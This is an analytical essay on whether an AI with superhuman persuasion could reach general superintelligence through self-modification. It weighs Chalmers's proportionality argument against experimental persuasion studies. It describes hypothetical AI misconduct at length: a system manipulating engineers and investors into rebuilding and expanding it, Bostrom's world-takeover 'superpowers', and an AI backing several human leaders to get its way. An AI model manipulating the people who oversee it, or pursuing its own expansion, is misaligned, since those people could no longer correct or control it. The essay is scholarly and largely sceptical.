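# Could extreme skill in one domain, such as persuasion, grow into general superintelligence through self-modification?

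## What the claim says and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over the work of designing AI systems. Each new system does that work better than the last, and the process soon produces superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most accounts of the process start with a machine that is already good at many things. Others start with a machine that is far better than people in one domain and unremarkable elsewhere, on the assumption that this one skill will lead to all the others.

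Persuasion makes the assumption easy to picture. Suppose a system can talk anyone into anything, but it can't prove theorems, writes poor software and knows nothing useful about AI design. It persuades engineers, their managers and their investors to rebuild it with more computing power and better training. The new version does more things well, is perhaps more persuasive too, and persuades them to rebuild it again. In this story, the system becomes superintelligent after enough rounds.

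In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Slightly super persuasion will do* guessed the reverse, that mathematics and programming would come first because their answers can be checked. The commenter then partly withdrew the guess, since language models could already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court. If Altman is right about the order, a superhuman persuader will exist for some time before a superintelligence does, and the claim is about what could happen during that time.

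### An argument that began with general machines

The general idea predates any system that could test it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, records that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959. The version usually quoted is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can. Chalmers (2010) recast the argument as numbered premises in *The Singularity* and spelled out the next step. If people designed this machine, and it can design better machines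 than people can, then it can design a machine better than itself. The same is true of the next machine, and so on.

Good's argument depends on the word "all". His machine is superhuman at everything, so it is superhuman at designing machines. That inference doesn't work for a machine that is superhuman only at persuasion. As it stands, his reasoning goes from general ability to more general ability, and it doesn't support the claim that a machine could start from one skill.

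A second gap affects even the general version. J. S. Hall asks the reader to grant that people can eventually build an artificial intellect equal to their own. That intellect could then build another equal to itself, but it doesn't follow that either could improve without limit. Good's definition avoids this problem by starting above the human level. However, every machine in the sequence must still be able to design a better one, and being cleverer than its designers guarantees only the first step.

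Later writers loosened the starting condition. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, requires only a machine that surpasses human skill at designing AI. The more recent *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from AI that can "meaningfully substitute for human research labour". Both conditions are narrower than Good's "all", but they keep the one activity his argument depends on. Skill at persuasion alone would not meet either condition.

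A machine that starts small and builds itself up is called a "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and defines it as an artificial general intelligence that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It may begin with very little intelligence, but Yudkowsky was emphatic that it does not begin narrow. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he expected a successful project to grow from a primitive general intelligence into a complex one, and he saw little value in single-domain tools as a step on the way. He expected human programmers to do nearly all the improving in the early stages, with the system contributing about as much as an optimizing compiler, a program that makes code run faster without changing its design. He wrote, "We cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core."

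Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, is a small precedent for self-modification that starts in a narrow domain. It modified its own rules of thumb and produced results that Yudkowsky called significant, if perhaps mildly exaggerated. MIRI describes it as self-improving in a limited domain and unable to reach human-level general intelligence. One old program on old hardware settles very little, but it does show that a program can modify itself without becoming more general.

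### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to the narrow version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization.

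Bostrom suggested that a system strong in some of these could build the ones it lacked. The guide's example is an AI that uses strong research skills to build social skills. Bostrom offered less support for the reverse, the persuasion story, in which social skill leads to research skill. He did allow that a system with only the strategizing superpower might get human programmers and computer scientists to make it the focus of their work on amplifying intelligence. The persuader that asks engineers to rebuild it is nearly the same case, with social manipulation in place of strategizing.

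Bostrom also wrote that it was unclear whether a system could hold some superpowers for long while lacking the rest, and that building a machine with any one of them looked "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general intelligence. If that is right, a master persuader would never have been narrow. To talk an engineer into a particular redesign, it would have to follow the engineer's objections, which would require knowing a good deal of engineering. The claim would then be trivially true, because the system was already general before it modified itself.

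The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) criticized a related passage in which Bostrom distinguished superintelligence by speed, by the number of minds working together and by quality of thought. Bostrom held that any of these could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks asked why speed would lead to quality. He argued that processors have become enormously faster, but that AI has improved because of better theories and algorithms and greater capacity, not because of speed itself. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects faster chips to produce better ideas. But Bostrom meant a mind that does research quickly, and such a mind might well find the better algorithms that Wilks credits. The objection still holds to the extent that one kind of gain leads to another only through research, which someone else does in the persuader's case.

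### What "unbounded" could mean

"Extreme" or "unbounded" skill can mean at least three things. One is that the domain has no ceiling, so skill can keep growing until success there is complete. Another is that the system is far more skilled than any human. The strongest claim is that the system is sure to win every contest it enters.

From here on, "unbounded" means that skill in the domain keeps growing with no ceiling short of complete success. Defining it as skill far above any human's would be too weak for the claim, because a system could reach that level and then stop improving, with no further gains to use for its own growth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and a chess program can go far past the champion before it stops improving. A guaranteed win in every contest would be too strong a requirement, because even flawless play loses from a lost position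 against a flawless opponent.

Persuasion seems not to fit this definition, because it has an obvious maximum. Let *p* be the probability that a listener holds a given belief when the conversation ends. *p* cannot exceed 1, so a system that already succeeds nine times in ten can improve only on the tenth. One could instead measure the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which do rise without limit. They are 9 when *p* is 0.9, 99 at 0.99, and 999 at 0.999. But raising the odds from 999 to 9,999 changes the outcome of fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

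Any room for growth has to lie elsewhere, in whom the system can persuade, what it can persuade them of, and how little it needs to do so. It could learn to persuade a suspicious expert or a hostile board as well as a friendly stranger, or to persuade ten million people in the same week. It could get people to spend five years and a fortune on a project, which is harder than getting them to agree that a film is good. It could also need less conversation, less computing power or less prior knowledge of the listener. A completely successful system could persuade anyone of anything with almost none of these.

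Seen this way, the rebuild requires less persuasion than the story describes. Only the limited number of people who control the engineers and the machines have to consent. Once they have agreed, further persuasive power can bring in more money and staff, but whether the rebuild works depends on what the engineers know.

### Skill and generality

A Go engine can become much more skilled without becoming more general, that is, without doing well at a wider range of tasks. It takes in a board position and outputs a move. As it gets stronger, its moves improve, to the point where professionals study them, but it still cannot add two numbers or write a sentence, because it accepts only board positions. MIRI makes the same distinction when it notes that machines already beat people at chess and at searching large databanks, while people keep the ability to adapt to radically new problems.

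Go, programming and persuasion also differ in whether and how a system could use them to change its own design. No move on a Go board alters the program playing the game. AI software is made of code, so a system skilled at programming might be able to change its design directly. A system skilled at persuasion would have to do so through other people, if it could at all.

### Editing oneself and asking to be rebuilt

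The persuader's route consists of human intervention, which the definition of seed AI rules out. From here on, "self-modification" covers both a system changing its own code, weights or training and a system getting others to make those changes. To edit itself well, a system needs access to its own workings and enough understanding to improve them. A persuader can rely on engineers for both, which makes its route look easier, but it is then limited by what they know and can do. Persuading everyone to build a superintelligence would not be enough if nobody yet knew how.

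Yudkowsky's paper distinguishes between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, an improver of constant ability works on a growing stock of material. Human brains, for example, have hardly changed in thousands of years but have worked on a growing culture. In a strongly self-improving process, the improver itself gets better. When people rebuild the persuader, they are the improver, and their conversation with it has not made them better at AI research. The process therefore stays weak until some rebuilt version can do design work of its own. Alignment Forum's *Recursive self improvement* makes a similar distinction, saying that plain self-improvement brings steady gains and that only improvement in the ability to improve makes each gain larger than the one before.

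Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* discussed a similar case with a different narrow skill. One imagined an AI that only traded shares and won a large part of the world's wealth, which its owners could then use to pay for research into more general AI. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before letting a single trader win that much. The exchange is informal, but it shows a weakness in every route that depends on other people, who may notice what is going on and stop cooperating. Persuasion is the skill best suited to dealing with that problem, which is probably why it is so often the example.

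### How a current language model is made

Whether any of this could happen to a real system depends on how such systems are made. A language model is a very large network of numbers, called weights. Developers have it repeatedly predict the next word fragment in an enormous and varied collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue text on almost any subject that people write about.

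Developers then train the model further, partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the procedure shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score might depend on whether code passes its tests or, for persuasion, on whether a listener's stated opinion changed. According to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Safety* (2026), improvements come increasingly from this later phase, and performance was still "jagged". For example, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models that excelled in complex settings could still fail at counting objects.

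The last part is the scaffold, an ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the system.

"Rebuilding" can therefore mean several things that take very different amounts of work and resources. Anyone who can write code can change a scaffold in an afternoon. Further training takes computing power, suitable data and a way of scoring the results. Building a new base model takes the most resources. The Alignment Forum page predicted that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks, which include language models, than for systems built for the purpose. This is plausible because the weights are billions of unlabeled numbers that nobody reads the way a programmer reads source code.

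A persuader made by reinforcement learning on top of a base model is "narrow" only in the sense that one of its skills is far stronger than the rest. The base model has already learned from text on chemistry, contract law and programming, including text about how to build language models. A Go engine trained only on Go has no knowledge of other subjects.

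## Turning the claim into conditions that can be tested

A persuader built on a base model contains some information about how people build language models, but that is far from being able to build a better one. The claim needs a link between the skill a system has and the skill of building AI. Chalmers calls the link that Good's argument relies on the "proportionality thesis". It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the best machine it can design should be 10% more intelligent than the best they could have designed.

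Section 3 of Chalmers's 2010 paper restates the argument without relying on the notion of intelligence, for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It replaces intelligence with any capacity that can be compared between systems. The argument does not require that capacity to be general, so it also works as a careful version of the narrow claim. Chalmers allowed that the process could in principle start from a system far below human level overall, provided it could improve itself or design better systems. But his clearest example of a system that could start the process was human beings, and he thought it "not obvious" that anything less intelligent would do.

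### A capacity and the capacity to build it

Chalmers defines a parameter as any function that assigns a positive number to each cognitive system, such as its strength at Go or its programming ability. He writes *G* for the capacity that might amplify itself and *H* for another capacity we care about, such as skill at science.

He then defines *G*′ (read "G prime") as the highest value of *G* that a system can build into another system. The two values can be very different. A Go champion who can't program has a high *G* and almost no *G*′. The engineers who built the first superhuman Go engines had a much higher *G*′ than *G*, since they could build a player far better than any of them.

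The argument also needs a way to say that one capacity rises with another, which Chalmers calls tracking. *G* strictly tracks *H* if, whenever one system has more *G* than another, it also has more *H*, by at least the same ratio:

*G*(a) > *G*(b) implies *H*(a)/*H*(b) ≥ *G*(a)/*G*(b)

A system with twice the *G* must have at least twice the *H*. Loose tracking is much less demanding, requiring only that for any level of *H*, there is a level of *G* above which every system has more *H* than that. A tenfold rise in *G* might then bring a barely noticeable rise in *H*.

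*G* is self-amplifying, relative to some starting system, if that system can build something with more *G* than it has itself, and if *G* strictly tracks *G*′ in every system downstream. A system is downstream if it belongs to a chain of creation that begins with the starting system and in which *G* keeps rising.

### Why *G* explodes

Suppose the starting system has a *G* of 100 and can build one with a *G* of 110, and does. The new system has 10% more *G*, so by strict tracking it has at least 10% more *G*′, which makes its *G*′ at least 121. It builds a system with a *G* of 121, which can build one with a *G* of at least 133.1. If the first step multiplies *G* by a ratio δ greater than 1, then *n* steps multiply it by at least δ to the power *n*, which grows without limit as *n* increases.

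Strict tracking means that the ratio of *G*′ to *G* never falls as *G* rises. If the first system can create one with 10% more *G*, every later system can also create one with at least 10% more *G* than its own, so the gains can compound with each generation.

The second premise is that *G* loosely tracks *H*. Since *G* passes every level, *H* does too, and Chalmers concludes that both will explode "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their capacities, such as a war or a decision not to proceed.

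If *G* grows by a steady 10% per generation, it passes 100 times its starting value in the 49th generation. *H* may take longer. If a hundredfold rise in *H* needed a thousandfold rise in *G*, it would take 73 generations. Chalmers points out that *G* has to amplify itself only for as many generations as the target requires.

The result changes if the gains shrink. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain is followed by gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total never exceeds about 1.21 times the starting level, however many generations follow. If the gains shrink more slowly, from 10% to a half of 10%, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, but more and more slowly.

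| Generations | Steady 10% | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ... | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

The last column grows without limit, but it needs about 60 billion billion generations to reach 100. The two shrinking patterns are identical over the first two generations and still close after five, so an observer watching a real system through a handful of rebuilds would have trouble telling which pattern it was following.

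The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller increases can reach a limit. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers answered that the definitions rule this out by setting a minimum size for each step. This answers the logical objection, but nobody has shown that real systems would take steps that large. Chalmers accepted this. He wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

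### The choice of scale

Whether a gain counts as proportionate depends on the scale. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of Elo ratings, which are used for chess and Go programs. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths on that basic measure is the odds of one beating the other.

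Suppose each generation of a Go engine doubles its strength, so every gain is 100% on the strength scale. On the usual Elo scale, each doubling adds about 120 points, so an engine rated 2,000 goes to 2,120 and then to 2,240, which are gains of 6% and 5.7%. Strict tracking holds on the strength scale but fails on the Elo scale, even though the engines and their games are the same.

This matters less for the question of whether growth ever stops, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But Ord notes that some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, if the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite, its accuracy has only reached 100%. The odds of persuading a listener behave the same way. Ord adds that a measure of progress in one domain could go to infinity while a broader measure stays finite, which would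 mean only that the system had finished with that domain. So we can't infer anything about *H* from an explosion in *G* alone, even when *G* is persuasion and the explosion is real.

### Go, programming and persuasion as *G*

If *G* is Go, the argument fails almost immediately, because playing Go doesn't build Go engines. Modern engines did learn by playing against themselves, so a stronger version gave the next one better practice. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that people designed the learning algorithm in those projects and that it stayed fixed. The algorithm used the engine's games to produce a better engine, but greater skill at Go didn't make the system any better at improving the algorithm.

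Programming is Chalmers's own candidate. He thought it not unreasonable that people could create programmers better than themselves, which could then create still better ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) relies on the same idea. It describes a coding agent (a language model in a scaffold that lets it write and run programs) that edits its own code. The paper treats self-improvement as "fundamentally a coding task", so it takes a better score on coding problems as evidence that the agent has also become better at improving itself.

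Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They let coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, which produced further versions, forming a family tree in each experiment. Two earlier methods use agents' coding scores to choose which one to modify next, so they compared those scores with the best result among each agent's descendants. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Even the highest leaves about four-fifths of the variation in descendants' success unexplained.

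That result is far from strict tracking, which allows no exceptions. But the test was limited, because the agents all descended from one starting program and the underlying language models did not change. A comparison between a poor programmer and an excellent one might show a much stronger link. Chalmers also requires tracking only within some class of systems, so a defender could look for a class in which it holds. Still, the result shows that coding skill is different from the ability to start a line of better coders, even where one would most expect the two to coincide.

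For persuasion, the answer depends on who builds the improved system. Zhang and colleagues observe that coding is a special case because the task and the self-modification draw on the same skill. They give the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which would not necessarily get better at modifying its own code. Likewise, if a persuader had to edit its own code, getting better at persuasion would not necessarily help.

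If other people do the building, the persuader does have some *G*′. Suppose its persuasive skill is 100, and the best engineers it can recruit know how to build a persuader with a skill of 150. Once they build it, the new persuader has 1.5 times the skill, so strict tracking requires its *G*′ to rise by the same ratio, from 150 to 225. But the same engineers still can't build anything above 150. The new persuader's extra skill might bring in more staff and computing power and raise that limit to 160 or 170. To reach 225, someone would have to learn how to build a persuader that skilled, and persuading people more effectively doesn't help them learn that.

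A persuader could instead teach its successor by example, using its best conversations as training material. Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument, suggested by a teacher in a Berkeley audience, in which a "superteacher" teaches even better teachers, who do the same in turn, setting off a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubted that a proportionality thesis holds for teaching, since a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. He also thought the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. This second doubt applies only partly to an artificial pupil, which has no human brain to limit it. The doubt about proportionality applies fully, because good examples show the successor only how to match its teacher.

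### Building a system that has the missing skill

A superhuman programmer might be hopeless at chemistry. Chalmers addresses this problem by weakening the second premise, so that *G* only needs to loosely track *H*′, the capacity to create systems that have *H*, rather than *H* itself. His example is happiness. There is little reason to think better designers are happier, but somewhat more reason to think they would be better at creating happy systems, if they chose to.

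This helps a system whose skill is programming. It doesn't have to learn chemistry itself, because it can write a separate program that does. Programming skill and the ability to produce skilled software are at least closely related, although the family trees of coding agents show that they can still differ a good deal.

The persuader gains much less, because its *H*′ for chemistry is the best chemistry system that people know how to build. Loose tracking requires that *H*′ can exceed any given level if *G* is high enough. If human knowledge limits how high *H*′ can go, even this weak premise fails.

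The persuader could still persuade people to build it a superhuman programmer, if they know how. Self-improvement could then accelerate. But the system would be using programming skill to improve its programming skill, and persuasion would only have started the process. Engineers who already wanted a superhuman programmer could build one without any persuasion.

Chalmers mentions another way to weaken the condition, which suits a system with more than one skill. Two capacities can be jointly self-amplifying, meaning that high values of both together lead to higher values of each. A system that was good at both persuasion and AI design could talk investors into buying computing power and then use it to design better AI. This is probably the most plausible version of the persuasion story, though it no longer starts with a system that has only one extreme skill.

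### What could stop the process

Chalmers sorts the possible failures into three kinds. Structural obstacles are reasons why no interesting capacity would amplify itself. There might be an upper limit close to our current level, people might be unable to build anything better than themselves, or returns might diminish. Correlation obstacles arise if some capacity amplifies itself but improves little else that we care about, for example if programming ability grew rapidly while the ability to solve scientific or social problems did not. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which leave the capacities intact but unused.

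In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), one of the commentaries on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. He measures an agent's intelligence by its average performance across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. On that measure a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, so intelligence has a maximum. No actual computer can run AIXI, and the maximum may be far above anything anyone will build. Chalmers counted Hutter among the four or so commentators who thought an intelligence explosion likely. An explosion is compatible with a maximum because a process that needs only 49 good generations can finish long before it nears the limit.

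Lower ceilings are a more practical worry. Ord lists several, including the best that any neural network could do with a given amount of computing power, and the shortage of training data about things people rarely put into words. He also notes that recent progress has relied heavily on tasks whose results a program can check. He suggests that current methods might level off on tasks without such a check, even with unlimited computing power. If so, an explosion could stop well short of superintelligence, and different explosions could stop at different places. This ceiling could be low for a persuader, because judgment about people and institutions is rarely written down and hard for programs to check.

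Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he was fairly optimistic about them. He argued that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results, and he compared Alan Turing, who gave us the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. The example is good but limited, because it compares two people at one point in history, and the argument needs the pattern to continue for dozens of generations of AI systems. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, directs his critique mainly at this growth assumption.

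Chalmers was inclined to think that manifestation obstacles were the most serious of the three kinds, and he expected the most likely defeaters to be motivational. People might not want to build such systems, or might actively stop others from building them, and the systems themselves might decline to create successors. When he discussed government prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government probably wouldn't try it, because a foreign power might then build the systems first.

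That ranking makes sense for a machine that is already better than people at designing AI, but it should be reversed for a persuader. A persuader handles motivational defeaters among people better than any other obstacle. It runs into trouble earlier, with the structural question of whether being more persuasive makes it better at building persuaders.

### Intelligence as a list and as a quantity

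An older objection is that arguments like this succeed only because the word "intelligence" changes its meaning halfway through. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post about Bostrom's book, argues that Bostrom sometimes treats intelligence as a list of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Building AI is on the list, so a machine that beats people at everything on it will beat them at building AI. At other times he treats intelligence as a single quantity, which can grow at a rate proportional to its current level. The argument for exponential growth requires this second meaning. But a machine could score very highly on some general measure of reasoning and still be useless at building AI, and if intelligence is really a list of separate skills, there may be no single quantity to grow.

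A commenter replied that the focus on a single quantity was a distraction, since an AI could improve several things at once. That is possible, and it resembles Chalmers's case of jointly self-amplifying capacities. But the defender then has more to show, because each thing must help to improve the others.

The objection does not apply to the first half of Chalmers's restated argument, because *G* is a single named capacity, it means the same thing in every line, and its relation to building is an explicit premise that can be checked. Thorstad, who is skeptical of the conclusion, also concedes in a footnote that arguments of this kind may not need to rely on general intelligence.

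Concluding that the result is a superintelligence requires the list of skills again, because superintelligence covers virtually all cognitive tasks and the argument establishes only one *H* at a time. To cover them all, *G* must loosely track science, law, military planning and every other skill on the list, or at least the capacity to build systems that have those skills. Chalmers acknowledges that which capacities go together is a substantive question, and he warns that correlations found in people may not hold in machines. His version avoids sliding between two meanings of one doubtful word, but it needs a long series of factual premises instead. Those premises might all be true or all be false together if one underlying ability, or a common pattern in AI test scores, explains most of them.

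### Five conditions

For a persuader, Chalmers's first premise covers three questions: how skilled the system is, whether that skill applies to its own design, and whether the gains continue. These are best checked separately, because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving AI, warns that even if a system demonstrably gets better at improving itself over a limited number of generations, sustained acceleration may not follow. It also leaves open whether advances in AI research would lead to broader capability.

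His other premise and his proviso about defeaters bring the total to five conditions. If any one fails, the original skill can't produce a superintelligence by this route, though people might still build one by other means.

1. Strength: the system is far better at its skill than the best people are, and the skill can keep growing. For persuasion, the evidence would be changes in what people believe and do, compared with what expert human persuaders achieve with the same audience and the same time.
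2. Access to the design: more of the skill means better changes to the system's own code, weights or training, made directly or through other people.
3. Transfer: the rebuilt systems also get better at tasks outside the original domain, or can build other systems that do, until the gains cover virtually all cognitive work. If every gain stays inside the domain, the outcome is an extraordinary persuader.
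4. Compounding: each generation can improve on itself by at least as large a ratio as the one before, for as many generations as superintelligence requires. A single successful rebuild is no evidence for this, and a short run of them is weak evidence.
5. Absence of defeaters: money, energy and computing power hold out, no disaster intervenes, and neither the people involved nor the systems themselves decide to stop.

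## Checking how strong AI persuasion is and whether it has a ceiling

There is now fairly good evidence that AI persuaders are more persuasive than the best people. In written conversation, they beat expert human persuaders by a clear but modest margin. Whether the skill can keep growing is harder to test, and most of the evidence so far points to limits, at least within a single conversation.

### AI against expert persuaders

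Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system arguing for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

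The researchers tried hard to give the human side a fair chance. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

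| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the elite debaters did, and led on all ten issues. No person's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Those estimates pull noisy scores toward the group's average, which could hide an unusually gifted person, but a check without that adjustment found no more high scorers than chance would produce.

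Among listeners who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the persuader came from.

### Where the advantage came from

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance. The AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. These figures differ from the 4.6 in the table because they come from an analysis that estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment.

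The researchers then made the AI match the debaters' reply length and speed. It had been answering in under a second with replies of about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI only tied the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

This result matters more for the persuasion story than the size of the AI's lead does, because the story depends on a system that understands people so well that it finds words nobody else would. These systems were about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater when given the same number of words and the same time. Their advantage came from the volume of information they delivered, about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic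 scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for it, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and people.

That analysis can't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. More claims might make a case look strong, or make each listener more likely to meet the one argument that appeals to them. The chat software may also have exaggerated the AI's advantage in volume, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. But the slowed AI's conversations ran longer than the coached debaters' (6.4 turns against 4.7), so the tie may slightly overstate how persuasive the slowed AI was.

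### Changing minds and changing behavior

To get a system rebuilt, a persuader needs engineers to act as well as agree. The fourth experiment measured action through donations. Listeners talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

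AI can also persuade people to sign petitions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with the models raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05. In the second, providing information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathized with the cause.

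So "persuasion" covers at least two skills, and the volume of information that gives AI its lead in one may help much less with the other. An AI would need both to persuade skeptical engineers to do years of work.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Whether AI persuasion can keep growing stronger depends partly on what has strengthened it so far. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The study varied the models' size, further training, instructions and information about the listener. As in the later work, people rated a statement before and after a conversation.

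Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the base model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Among models that their developers had trained further, size and persuasiveness were not reliably related. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different further training, differed by 3.5 points.

The team also built a method to make models more persuasive. At each turn a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade the listener most. This added 2.3 points for open-source models. It raised a small model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, level with one version of the far larger GPT-4o. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with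 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Personal information about the listener, which many people expect to be what makes AI persuasion dangerous, added only 0.4 points.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, fact-checks rated 62% of its claims as accurate, down from 78% under other instructions. False claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up increased its false claims without making it more persuasive. The errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims. Listeners in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing them. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. An AI engineer would probably be better at noticing false claims about AI engineering.

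The researchers estimated that a model built for maximum persuasion, combining the best of everything they tested, would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### The argument over a ceiling

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) suggested an "imminent ceiling" of about 12 points for the persuasive effect of short written messages. The study showed 25,982 Americans messages written by 24 language models or by people. Returns to model size diminished sharply, apparently because larger models were better mainly at writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did perfectly. The forecast was explicitly about fixed messages and may still be right for them, but it was a poor guide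 to other formats. The 2025 experiments found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

People who expect a more general ceiling often argue from evolution. The forum post *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was a current model, points out that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from avoiding manipulation, so strangers should find few easy ways to control us. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* argued instead that selection shaped human minds for persuasion far more than for mathematics. If so, people are already close to the top of this skill, and a machine has less room to surpass them.

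Some historical evidence suggests that persuasion has a ceiling. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work. A salesperson's success depends heavily on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Famous leaders generally rose to power once, in circumstances that suited them, and there is no clear case of someone who could do it repeatedly in unrelated societies. Even programs to control minds, such as the CIA's MKUltra, produced little.

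The other side argues from the same leaders that an AI could surpass every human persuader. Some cult founders, politicians and salespeople have an extraordinary hold on certain listeners. None of them can persuade everybody, but most people may be susceptible to someone. A system that could use whichever approach suited each listener would have the combined strengths of every good persuader. The main post in *Slightly super persuasion will do* adds that an AI could back several human leaders at once and drop those who made no progress, so it wouldn't need to be sure of any single one.

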